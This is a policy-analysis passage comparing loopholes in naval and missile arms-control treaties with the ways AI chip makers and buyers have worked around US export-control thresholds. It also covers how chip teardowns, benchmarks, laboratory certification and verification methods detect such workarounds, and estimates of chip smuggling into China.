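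The tonnage limit didn't measure gun size, so Germany could put large guns on a small ship. Its innovations in welding and engines were real, but they weren't enough to keep the ships within the limit. Germany declared 10,000 tons for each of the three, but the successive ships displaced 10,600, 11,550 and 12,340 tons.

When the Allies learned about the design, they tried to stop it. Germany offered to halt construction if it could join the Washington system with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused to reopen Versailles. The design's declared figures complied with the treaty, so the Allies had no legal way to prevent construction. In 1935 Britain gave up on the old limits and, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), agreed to let Germany build up to 35% of British naval strength within the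 Washington and London rules.

### Missile launchers and warheads

The naval treaties of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, had the opposite weakness. It froze the number of fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launchers on submarines, but it didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

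Both countries could therefore put more warheads on each missile. In 1970, the United States had begun to deploy missiles whose warheads could strike separate targets. Replacing a single-warhead missile with a Minuteman III gave it three warheads on the same launcher, and its Poseidon submarine missiles typically carried about ten each. The negotiators knew about these warheads but had failed to agree on limits, so neither side was cheating by adding them.

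SALT I also prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States said in its own statement that it would count a missile as heavy if its volume was significantly larger than that of the largest existing light missile. The Soviet Union replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which weighed about twice as much at launch and carried six warheads. American critics called this a violation, but the Soviet Union had not accepted the American definition.

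SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, finally defined a heavy missile as one that exceeded the heaviest light missile then deployed, the SS-19. The disputed missile thus set the new limit, much as the MI325X seems to have set BIS's ceiling in January 2026.

New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. But it counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever the aircraft could carry. An American B-52H can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 40 of them could carry 800 weapons and count as 40 warheads. Both sides accepted this undercount knowingly. Bombers are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise attack, and neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on board. A country that built more bombers to benefit from the rule would have been using an exclusion both sides had agreed to.

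### Missile ranges

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting countries founded in 1987, applies its strictest guidelines to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Many missiles with that range but a smaller payload face looser controls. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just below both figures. Russia's own forces have a version with a much longer range.

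BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia and India developed together, had a stated range of 290 kilometres. Russia belonged to the regime, but India did not join until June 2016. The following March, India tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres. Nine months is very little time to redesign a missile, so the original probably had range that its makers had chosen not to use or declare. Indian press reports have attributed some of the later increases to software, but India and Russia haven't published enough to confirm that.

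A software limit shouldn't have much effect on a missile's status under the regime. Under its technical annex, exporters should calculate range from the design's maximum capability with full fuel tanks, ignoring operational restrictions. They should also consider how much farther the missile could fly with a lighter payload. BIS's chip rules contain no equally clear instruction about capability that a manufacturer has disabled.

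The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile was about facts more than definitions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out, which left little room to declare a range far below the real one.

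In 2018 the United States said Russia had first tested the 9M729 missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile ground launcher. Each test could look lawful alone, but together they would let Russia develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military officials, but they couldn't tell its range from the outside. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

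### Lawful design and violation

The table sorts the main cases by the kinds of gaming defined at the start.

| Case | Kind of gaming | Breach of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty cruisers | Fitting the threshold; spreading tonnage over more ships | Only by overweight ships, such as the Myōkō class |
| Ryūjō | Using an exclusion | False weight |
| Mogami class | Fitting the threshold with latent capability | False weight |
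| Deutschland class | Adding an unmeasured feature | False weight |
| Several warheads per missile | Adding an unmeasured feature | None |
| SS-19 | Using an undefined term | None under any agreed definition |
| New START bombers | Using an exclusion | None |
| BrahMos | Fitting the threshold | None established |
| 9M729 | Misreporting, according to the United States | Disputed |

Japan and Germany combined clever, lawful design with false weight figures, often because the lawful design was already as light as they could make it and they could not offset the weight of an added hangar or more armour. Regulators should therefore look especially closely at products that fall just under a threshold but offer more than expected at that level.

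The lies were also limited in size. Ryūjō was about 25% over its declared weight, the Mogami class 29% and the heaviest Deutschland 23%. In the comments on a Naval Gazing article, the blog's author estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30% of excess weight by misreporting how deep a ship sat in the water, but that a larger excess would become obvious. The later article argues that the treaties were worthwhile even against cheats, because it was better to face a 12,000-ton ship declared at 10,000 tons than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns.

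That argument is persuasive for cruisers but weaker for the SALT I launchers, because the number of uncounted warheads could grow several times over without anyone lying. The naval system broke down over politics, when Japan demanded parity with Britain and the United States and left after they refused.

### Treaty responses that worked

Revising definitions worked best when the parties were already due to meet. The London conference closed the small-carrier exclusion before Japan had finished its first such ship, and no other country had time to exploit it. Later definitions were harder to escape by changing a single feature. A 1947 treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand treats any ship as a war vessel if it has one of several features, such as a gun above 4.7 inches, torpedo launchers or armour more than an inch thick. BIS made a similar change in 2023, when it began controlling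 chips with high TPP whatever their link speed.

The 1936 treaty also created a gap between cruisers and capital ships. Until 1943, parties could not lay down cruisers above 8,000 tons or ordinary capital ships below 17,500 tons, although an escape clause let them resume building larger cruisers if another country's construction threatened their security. Naval Gazing explains that the lower limit for capital ships was meant to stop navies from building large cruisers under another name. The gap also made lying less useful, because a party that declared a ship at 8,000 tons would have had to conceal another 9,500 tons to build the smallest permitted capital ship.

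Missile negotiators tried to define when a modified weapon became a new one. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile and treated a change of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or payload capacity as creating a new type. A percentage threshold helps only if both sides can measure the original design as well as the modified one. The United States and the Soviet Union later argued about whether the Soviet SS-25 was a new missile or a modified SS-13. In START I, signed in 1991, they added criteria that were easier to check, such as the number of stages and the type of fuel.

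Attributed counting avoids some of these disputes by assigning the same value to every weapon of a type, whatever its owner says it carries. Under SALT II, once a party had tested a type of missile with several warheads, all missiles of that type counted as having them. The Soviet Union also agreed to count some launchers of single-warhead missiles at two bases as multiple-warhead launchers, because they looked too much like SS-19 launchers. This method overcounts some weapons but removes the need to look inside each one. The equivalent for chips would be to rate every product made from the same die at the speed of the fastest.

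A treaty can also attribute too few warheads to a weapon. START I counted each American bomber with long-range cruise missiles as ten warheads, up to a set number of bombers, although each could carry 20. New START reduced the figure to one.

Limits on testing worked because missile tests are visible from a distance and few militaries would trust an untested weapon. SALT II prohibited testing existing land-based missiles with more warheads than they had already carried in tests. A country that wanted to add warheads would have had to test the new design and risk detection, or deploy it untested.

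Consultative commissions have a mixed record. SALT I's Standing Consultative Commission quietly dealt with several complaints, including a Soviet one about shelters the United States had put over missile silos during construction. The INF Treaty's commission met about the 9M729 but couldn't resolve the dispute. A commission can settle what an unclear term means if both sides want the treaty to survive, but it can't do much when one side denies the facts and the other can't inspect the weapon.

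### How far the comparison with chips holds

Naval architects and chip designers both responded to thresholds by building up to the limit, adding capability the metric left out and keeping hardware upgradable. The main differences are in speed and number.

Most of the damage from a gap in a chip rule can occur before negotiators arrange to meet, because chips can be modified faster than warships can be built and are made in much larger numbers. Ryūjō took three and a half years to go from the shipyard to the fleet, so diplomats could change the rules during its construction. Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the links on a chip it was already selling, and BIS took a year to respond. Japan built only one Ryūjō and four Mogamis, while Nvidia's expected losses on the H20 in 2025 imply something like half a million chips.

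The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical change eight years after it took effect. Chips would become about 48 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic in eight years at the rate of improvement Del Sozzo and colleagues found. A treaty on chips would need a review every year or so, or a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically.

Small chips also combine better than small ships. Several cruisers with 8-inch guns couldn't replace a battleship, because their shells would have had difficulty penetrating its armour. Ten well-linked chips, each with a tenth of an H100's arithmetic performance, can do much of an H100's work, so limiting size but not number is less effective for chips than it was for cruisers.

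Testing bans would be hard to apply to AI chips. A missile test needs a range and gives off signals that other countries can record, but an engineer can test a chip on a bench. A similar ban might be possible for very large training runs, because they use a lot of electricity.

Other differences favour the regulator. Under the Washington treaty, a capital ship had to serve for 20 years before its owner could replace it, so an advantage gained through a loophole could last far longer than it would with a chip, which is soon outdated. Chip makers also produce thousands of nearly identical copies, so an inspector who opens one learns a great deal about the rest, whereas a navy could alter one ship and leave others of its class unchanged.

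The Washington and London treaties restricted every party, which gave each some reason to preserve the system. Versailles restricted only Germany, whose governments had little interest in the treaty's success. US export controls are closer to Versailles in this respect, since the Chinese buyers they restrict never agreed to them. But BIS can amend its rules alone, whereas the other Allies needed France's consent to change Germany's terms and didn't get it.

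## Detection by teardown and independent benchmarking

Anyone who doubts a chip maker's figures can open the chip (a teardown) or run test programs on it (a benchmark). A teardown shows which circuits the chip contains, and so roughly the upper limit on how many operations per second it could perform. A benchmark gives only a lower limit, because the chip may have a faster mode that the tester didn't use. A large gap between the two suggests that the maker has switched off part of the chip or that the tester has missed something.

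### What a teardown can establish

Technicians open the package, measure the dies and grind them down layer by layer, taking photographs as they go. Repeated blocks in the photographs are usually processor cores or memory. Technicians also examine thin slices under an electron microscope to see the shape and spacing of the transistors, which identify the manufacturing process and often the foundry.

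SemiAnalysis's new teardown laboratory used these methods on the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that the Chinese foundry SMIC makes for Huawei. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a die of about 140 square millimetres with tall, narrow fins, which means its transistors are non-planar. If this were an AI chip, BIS would therefore count the die's area towards performance density. The analysts warn that their fin measurements come from a handful of cuts and are approximate. Die area is much easier to measure accurately.

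TPP is harder to establish because photographs don't show how fast a chip runs. The estimate is:

operations per second = cores × multiply-accumulates per core per cycle × 2 × cycles per second

Zuo and colleagues write that each of the two compute dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic. If each core performs 4,096 16-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle, a single die would have a TPP of about 4,720 at 1.5 GHz and 5,980 at 1.9 GHz. The first figure is below the 4,800 threshold and the second is well above it, but photographs of the die would be identical in both cases.

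Two estimates of the earlier Ascend 910B's performance differ by about 6%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, write that Huawei has never published specifications for the chip itself. They use 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while a teardown-based estimate is 400 trillion. These figures give a TPP of 6,016 or 6,400, and BIS would control the chip either way. The same uncertainty would make it impossible to classify an H20, whose TPP is only 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold.

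Photographs also show cores that the maker has disabled. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says that most 910B and 910C chips ship with some computing elements disabled because of poor yields. An analyst who counted every core would overstate the chips' speed, and the error would be much larger for the H20, which has nearly half its blocks disabled.

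Teardowns are especially useful for checking whether a maker has added silicon to lower a chip's performance density. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that the original Ascend 910 has a compute die, an input-output die, four memory stacks and two dummy dies included for uniformity. A regulator relying on a datasheet might not know that the dummy dies contain no circuits. In the Kirin 9050 Pro, a newer phone processor, Huawei stacks one die on another in a design it calls LogicFolding. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, reports that a teardown found mostly cache and input-output circuits on the lower die. Such stacking would lower a data-centre chip's performance density, as it does for AMD's MI325X.

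### TechInsights and Huawei

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for clients, made the best-known discoveries about Huawei's AI hardware. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, one of Huawei's accelerator cards, and ground down the processor. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (2024) cited anonymous sources who said the processor was an Ascend 910B made by TSMC.

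A later teardown settled a dispute about the 910C. Tom's Hardware had written that the chip contained only one compute die and had nothing to do with TSMC. Huawei's engineers describe two identical compute dies, and TechInsights concluded that TSMC had made the dies in several samples. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) adds that the samples contained parts from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. These findings are relevant to whether suppliers broke export rules, but they don't show how fast the 910C is.

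After months of speculation about the Kirin 9030's manufacturing process, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as SMIC's N+3 from measurements of the chip. SemiAnalysis's laboratory later reached the same conclusion. The two companies are competitors, which makes their agreement more convincing.

### Measuring speed

Engineers measure a chip's peak speed with microbenchmarks, small programs that repeat one instruction on all the arithmetic circuits. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested an H800 on a standard plug-in card, which has a power limit of 350 watts and is slower than the H800s in DeepSeek's servers. The table shows the results for 16-bit inputs with 32-bit totals.

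| Test | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Published peak | 756.5 | 12,104 |
| New instructions, matrices of zeros, short run | 728.5 | 11,656 |
| New instructions, random numbers, short run | 665.4 | 10,646 |
| New instructions, random numbers, long run | 583 | 9,328 |
| Older instructions | 490.7 | 7,851 |

The same chip could appear to have a TPP anywhere from 7,851 to 11,656, depending on the test's instructions, data and length. Nvidia introduced new instructions with this generation, and programs written for earlier chips can't use its full speed. Random numbers slow the chip down because they make its circuits switch more often and use more power. During the long test, the chip reached its power limit and reduced its clock speed. To measure the peak, a tester should run the new instructions on zeros, although no customer would run such a program.

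Chips can also exceed their ratings. When Luo and colleagues ran 8-bit integer arithmetic on all-zero inputs, the H800 performed 1,534 trillion operations per second, 1.4% above its published peak. Nvidia had calculated that peak at 1,620 megahertz, but the chip can run at 1,755. The same 1.4% excess would raise an H20's TPP from 2,368 to 2,401, enough to bring it under export controls.

The researchers' RTX 4090, a gaming card, was nearly 8% faster than its 8-bit rating because it ran at 2,710 megahertz instead of the official 2,520. The 4090D, which Nvidia cut back by 11% for China, has a published TPP of about 4,700. If it exceeded its rating by the same proportion, its measured TPP would be about 5,070, above the 4,800 limit for gaming cards. BIS normally accepts the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature, so the higher measurement wouldn't automatically change the card's status.

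The measured speed also depends on the number format the tester chooses. The RTX 4090 multiplied 16-bit numbers at 358 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals, but only 179 trillion with 32-bit totals. TPP doesn't depend on the width of the total, so a tester who measured only with 32-bit totals would get half the correct value.

Memory tests are more consistent. Luo and colleagues measured 90% to 92% of the published bandwidth on all three chips they tested. At those ratios, a chip that measured 5,950 gigabytes per second could be rated slightly above BIS's ceiling of 6,500. Link test results depend on transfer size. Li and colleagues found that eight H100s reached 87% efficiency in a standard data exchange with 64-megabyte transfers and 93% with 2-gigabyte transfers.

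Full workloads, such as running a language model or the tests in MLPerf, come closer to measuring the performance a buyer gets, but they are a poor way to check a chip's rating. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, the H800 generated 433 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the RTX 4090, a gaming card, generated 527. The H800 has more than twice the RTX 4090's 16-bit peak and twice its memory bandwidth, but the prompts and answers were short, and the software made little use of the H800's newer features.

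There is much less independent evidence about Ascend chips. The most detailed results for the 910C come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, which is partly Huawei's own work. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) compares programs on the 910B and lists the chip's peak as a theoretical value. It also notes that programs written with Triton-Ascend, a version of a popular tool for programming AI chips, respond far more slowly than those in Huawei's own library. An outsider using ordinary tools would therefore probably underestimate the hardware.

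Li and colleagues, who work for a Shanghai company developing a system for metering computing power, compared scores based on datasheets with scores adjusted using test results. The two differed by 10.5% for Nvidia's H200, 31.1% for the Ascend 910B and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. The Ascend's gap was in the opposite direction to the other two, so no single correction would work for every maker. These scores are weak evidence about TPP because they combine arithmetic with other features, and outsiders can't reproduce the adjusted ones from datasheets.

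### What testers can miss

A chipmaker can write firmware that recognises a test and slows the chip while the test runs. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining worked in much the same way. A well-known benchmark should be easy to recognise, but testers can make this harder by writing new programs and keeping them secret.

Benchmarks also miss any format or instruction that the tester doesn't know about. A state that makes chips for its own use could document an 8-bit mode and keep a 4-bit mode secret. A teardown might reveal the extra circuits, but an analyst might struggle to work out what they do. A software key, new firmware or a change in the power limit can also enable features after the test.

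The unit a laboratory tears down may not represent the product. SemiAnalysis found memory from both Samsung and the Chinese company CXMT in the same model of Huawei phone, so a laboratory that opened only one phone would have named only one supplier. A company that expects a teardown could also keep its better chips for itself and send compliant ones to customers who might resell them.

The table matches the two methods with the ways of gaming a metric.

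| Route | Teardown | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a chip just below a threshold | Measures area well and TPP roughly | Measures TPP, but small errors can decide the result |
| Adding memory bandwidth or faster links | Identifies the memory and link circuits | Measures both rates |
| Using shorter number formats | May reveal extra arithmetic circuits | Measures every format the tester can program |
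| Skipping zeros | Rarely useful | Measures the gain from known patterns |
| Splitting a chip into packages | Shows what each package contains | Shows how well the packages work together |
| Adding silicon to lower density | Distinguishes blank, memory and arithmetic areas | No use |
| Buying many small chips | No use | No use, except to measure a whole cluster |
| Limiting speed with firmware | Shows spare circuits | Measures only the speed available that day |
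| Using analog or optical arithmetic | Identifies the type of circuit | Measures speed and error, but can't settle the bit length |
| Declaring false values | Can expose a false area, process or maker | Can expose a chip that is faster than declared |

### The US laboratory test

Under the January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200, an independent laboratory must certify each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be able to check TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule doesn't describe any security test.

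The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the work there. No company with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. The laboratory can't own a stake in any party to the sale or benefit from the export beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The exporter still chooses the laboratory, which gives laboratories a commercial reason to be lenient.

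A more serious weakness is that the laboratory has to confirm that each figure is "at or below" the declared value, so a chip can pass because a careless test understates its performance. If a laboratory had tested the plug-in H800 with the older instructions, it could have certified a declared TPP of 8,000, two-thirds of the published value. BIS doesn't specify the programs, number formats, input data or clock settings that laboratories should use.

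BIS also allows a laboratory to test a representative sample, without saying how large it must be. If a share s of the chips in a large shipment is non-compliant, a random sample of n chips will miss all of them with probability:

(1 − s)ⁿ

A laboratory must test 29 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one non-compliant chip if 10% of the shipment is non-compliant, and 299 if 1% is. Running programs on 299 chips doesn't damage them, but opening that many would destroy about $3 million worth of chips at $10,000 each, so a sensible plan would be to benchmark hundreds and open a few. Testing one chip may be enough to check a design if every unit is identical, but not to find a few substituted chips.

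Testing may not have been the requirement's only purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as a way to route chips made in Taiwan through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal analysis, also says that the tariff would presumably have to be paid first on chips entering the country for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology is also sceptical of the accompanying checks on customers, because buyers can redirect chips inside China and hide behind shell companies.

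In late February 2026, Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* reported that the safeguards were still holding up exports. Some H200s reached China in August, so exporters presumably obtained the necessary certificates. The laboratories don't appear to have published their results or methods, so it is hard to judge whether the tests were demanding.

### Ratings of verification methods

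Laboratory tests do not show where chips go afterwards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways to check a chip's location, user or use. They think regulators could introduce all ten in about a year.

| Method | Checks | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High |
| Random demands to return a chip | Location | Novel | High |
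| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | Location | Novel | High |
| Remote video inspections | Location | Relatively established | Medium |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Relatively established | Medium |
| Checks of export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low |
| Stricter checks on customers | User | Established | Medium |
| Audits of those customer checks | User | Relatively established | Medium |
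| Audits of the computing that cloud companies provide | Use | Novel | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low |

These methods are most useful against buyers who accumulate chips or hide who owns them. None measures a chip's performance, but some could be combined with tests that do. If an owner has to return a randomly chosen chip at short notice, a laboratory can benchmark it and look for new firmware or other changes since export. That would help detect features enabled after the first test.

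Inspectors also need to switch equipment on. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and left non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. A short benchmark on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas.

Ansari agrees that on-site inspection is ready for use. The strictest form of auditing he discusses combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of hardware samples, but the researchers who proposed it say it isn't yet feasible. He reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

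BIS would need help to do much of this. Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors carry out many of the checks, but the United States doesn't yet have a system for accrediting them.

### Access and secrecy under a treaty

Private laboratories can usually test only the chips they can buy. TechInsights obtained an Ascend card commercially, but outsiders could not do the same if a state kept its best chips in government data centres.

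States can also obstruct the laboratories. On 9 October 2025, six days after the news about TSMC dies in the 910C, China added TechInsights to its Unreliable Entity List, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* says that people and organisations in China may no longer do business with the company or send it data. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, says the listing also covers nine subsidiaries and has no stated end date. TechInsights still published its analysis of the Kirin 9030 two months later, so the ban didn't prevent it from obtaining a phone.

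Under a treaty, inspectors would need the right to take samples. They could choose chips at random as they leave the factory, which is more reliable than accepting chips the maker selects. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with processes below 14 nanometres in 2023, so a small inspectorate could cover the known ones but would miss any secret factory.

Makers would object that a teardown exposes their designs to competitors, and a government might fear that a rival would use one to look for security flaws. These objections are strong for chips that a state has never sold, but weaker for chips already on sale, because anyone can buy one and pay a laboratory to open it. Benchmarks are less intrusive, since the tester learns a chip's speeds but not its layout.

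Scher and Thiergart propose data centres that all parties trust, where inspectors could rerun part of a declared workload without leaking its contents. The parties could run a chip laboratory on the same principle. Staff from each side would watch the tests, and the laboratory would report only die area, the number of arithmetic units and the highest speed in each format. The parties would have to agree on test programs beforehand without letting the maker design firmware around them. Each side could, for example, bring some programs that the other sees only on the day.

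### From first sale to a reliable finding

Laboratories can examine new phone chips quickly. Huawei had announced the Kirin 9050 Pro by 15 September 2026, as Amir (2026) reported in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*, and news of its teardown appeared about three weeks later. Detailed analysis takes longer. TechInsights identified the Kirin 9030's process on 11 December 2025, then published *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (TechInsights, 2026) on 28 January and *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (TechInsights, 2026) on 13 March, three months after identifying the process.

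AI chips have taken longer because they are harder to obtain. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis was already describing systems built from the 910C. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses, which it released only to subscribers. The public did not learn about the TSMC dies until October. Outside laboratories can correct public information and help regulators write the next rule, but a maker may have sold many chips before the laboratories finish. Inspectors who tested samples at the factory could stop a shipment before it left.

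## Does gaming defeat a compute limit?

A sceptic can use the record of redesigned chips to argue that limits on compute are futile:

1. Every metric leaves out something that adds capability.
2. Designers can shift towards it at a tolerable cost.
3. They do so faster than governments revise the rules.
4. The shift goes undetected or unpunished.

Therefore, limits on compute do not bind.

Each premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In economics, a limit binds if removing it would change what people choose. Nvidia would have sold H100s to China if it could have, so the US limits did bind, and redesign only reduced their effect. The sceptic has to show that redesign reduced the effect to almost nothing.

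Whether gaming defeats a limit also depends on the limit's purpose. Making a rival pay more may be enough for an export rule, but not for a treaty that caps capability.

### What metrics leave out

The sceptic is right that every metric leaves something out. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies two mistakes in the 2022 rule. BIS put too much weight on link speed, and it underestimated what a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, which CSIS calls "radically inefficient, perhaps", but effective. BIS could fix the first mistake by changing the parameters. The second is harder because no measurement of a single chip shows how many chips a buyer owns.

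Some gaps in a compute limit have nothing to do with hardware, so a better definition of an AI chip wouldn't close them. *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both companies have Chinese owners. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

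### What the detour costs

Gains from different kinds of gaming multiply only if they relieve different bottlenecks. Suppose a designer doubles the H20's memory bandwidth, and the operator stores a 70-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 8. For a single user, these changes together raise the maximum speed from 57 to about 200 tokens per second. With 64 users, the original H20 already reaches its arithmetic limit of about 2,100 total tokens per second, so neither change helps.

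Other gains interfere with each other. Sparsity and 4-bit arithmetic both discard information, and the pruned 4-bit model in Qin's tests solved far fewer maths problems than the dense one. Buying more chips combines best with the other methods, because any improvement to one chip applies to every chip.

H20 sales give a rough idea of how much arithmetic performance buyers lose when chips are designed to comply with the thresholds. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025. Their combined arithmetic performance equalled that of about 220,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.5 million H20s. At the price ratio Gao and colleagues reported, the same money would have bought about 515,000 H800s. The buyers therefore got about 43% of the arithmetic performance they could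 have had without the 2023 thresholds, but more than three times the memory bandwidth.

A loss of that size slows a rival that wants to train large models but doesn't stop it. SemiAnalysis has documented many of the loopholes but still writes that the rules have slowed Chinese progress. A CSIS report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025) says China's AI ecosystem remains competitive with that of the United States. Both can be true because a country can build competitive models with less computing power if its engineers use it well.

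The US government's decisions have changed the gap more than any redesign. When it approved the H200, the TPP gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated fell from 23.6 to 3.54, its level under the 2022 rule, and the gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 to 2.57. These ratios describe what the rules allow, not what buyers received. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China under the new licences.

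Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls can preserve a lead for long. They point out that Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. But they cite a forecast that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. Even a delay could matter if AI improves quickly in the meantime.

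### How quickly rules catch up

Designers have clearly been faster than regulators.

| Way around the controls | Available from | US response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links on the A800 | Autumn 2022 | Revised rule effective November 2023 | About a year |
| H20 below the 2023 thresholds | 2024 | Licence requirement in April 2025, eased in July | About a year |
| Renting controlled chips abroad | October 2022 | Remote-access rule in November 2026 | Four years |

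Chips sold during these delays keep working, but they lose value as newer chips get faster. At the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a chip just under three years old is a quarter as fast as a new one. A one-year gap therefore gives a rival a substantial but temporary gain, provided the regulator doesn't leave another gap open. The gap is more serious under a treaty that bans a particular kind of model, because a party needs to train that model only once.

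The next revision can also leave a maker with stock it can't sell, as the H20 ban did to Nvidia.

### Detection when redesign is lawful

Nvidia sold the A800 openly and legally, so BIS didn't need laboratory tests to discover it and had no offence to punish. Detecting a lawful redesign helps only if it prompts regulators to change the rule. For these chips, the sceptic's argument about detection therefore adds little to the argument about speed.

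Detection matters much more when a maker declares false values or a buyer smuggles chips. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of the chips diverted to China, with a median of 25%. It bases that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can often trace earlier shipments, but by then those chips may already be in Chinese data centres.

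### Did smuggling replace redesign?

Aarne and Petrie offer the best reply to the sceptic. They write that the October 2023 definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that widespread smuggling then replaced lawful circumvention. On this view, smuggling is evidence that the definition worked, because buyers would have little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100 if they could legally buy something just as good.

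Lawful chip redesign continued alongside smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 159,000 H100s in 2024, measured by dense 8-bit arithmetic. That is the same order of magnitude as the H20s imported up to April 2025.

Prices help explain why there was a market for both smuggled chips and legal H20s. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. An H20 buyer paid about 2.3 times as much per unit of arithmetic as an H800 buyer, so a smuggled H100 may have been the cheaper way to get training capacity. Per unit of memory bandwidth, a smuggled H100 cost five to seven times as much as an H20, so a company that mainly wanted to generate text had good reason to buy legally.

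The 2025 ban on the H20 provides some evidence that buyers substitute smuggled chips for legal ones. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips were smuggled into China between April and July. It adds that black-market demand seemed to fall when the United States first lifted the ban. But Nvidia's much faster B200 also became available to smugglers around then, and buyers might have wanted it even without the ban. H20 imports had averaged over $1 billion a month, so the reported smuggling replaced only part of the lost trade.

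The total amount of smuggling is very uncertain. The think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk made earlier estimates, which Epoch AI converts to H100 equivalents. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

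Epoch AI estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. Its estimates imply that smugglers moved three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024 but only two-thirds more chips, because they switched to faster models.

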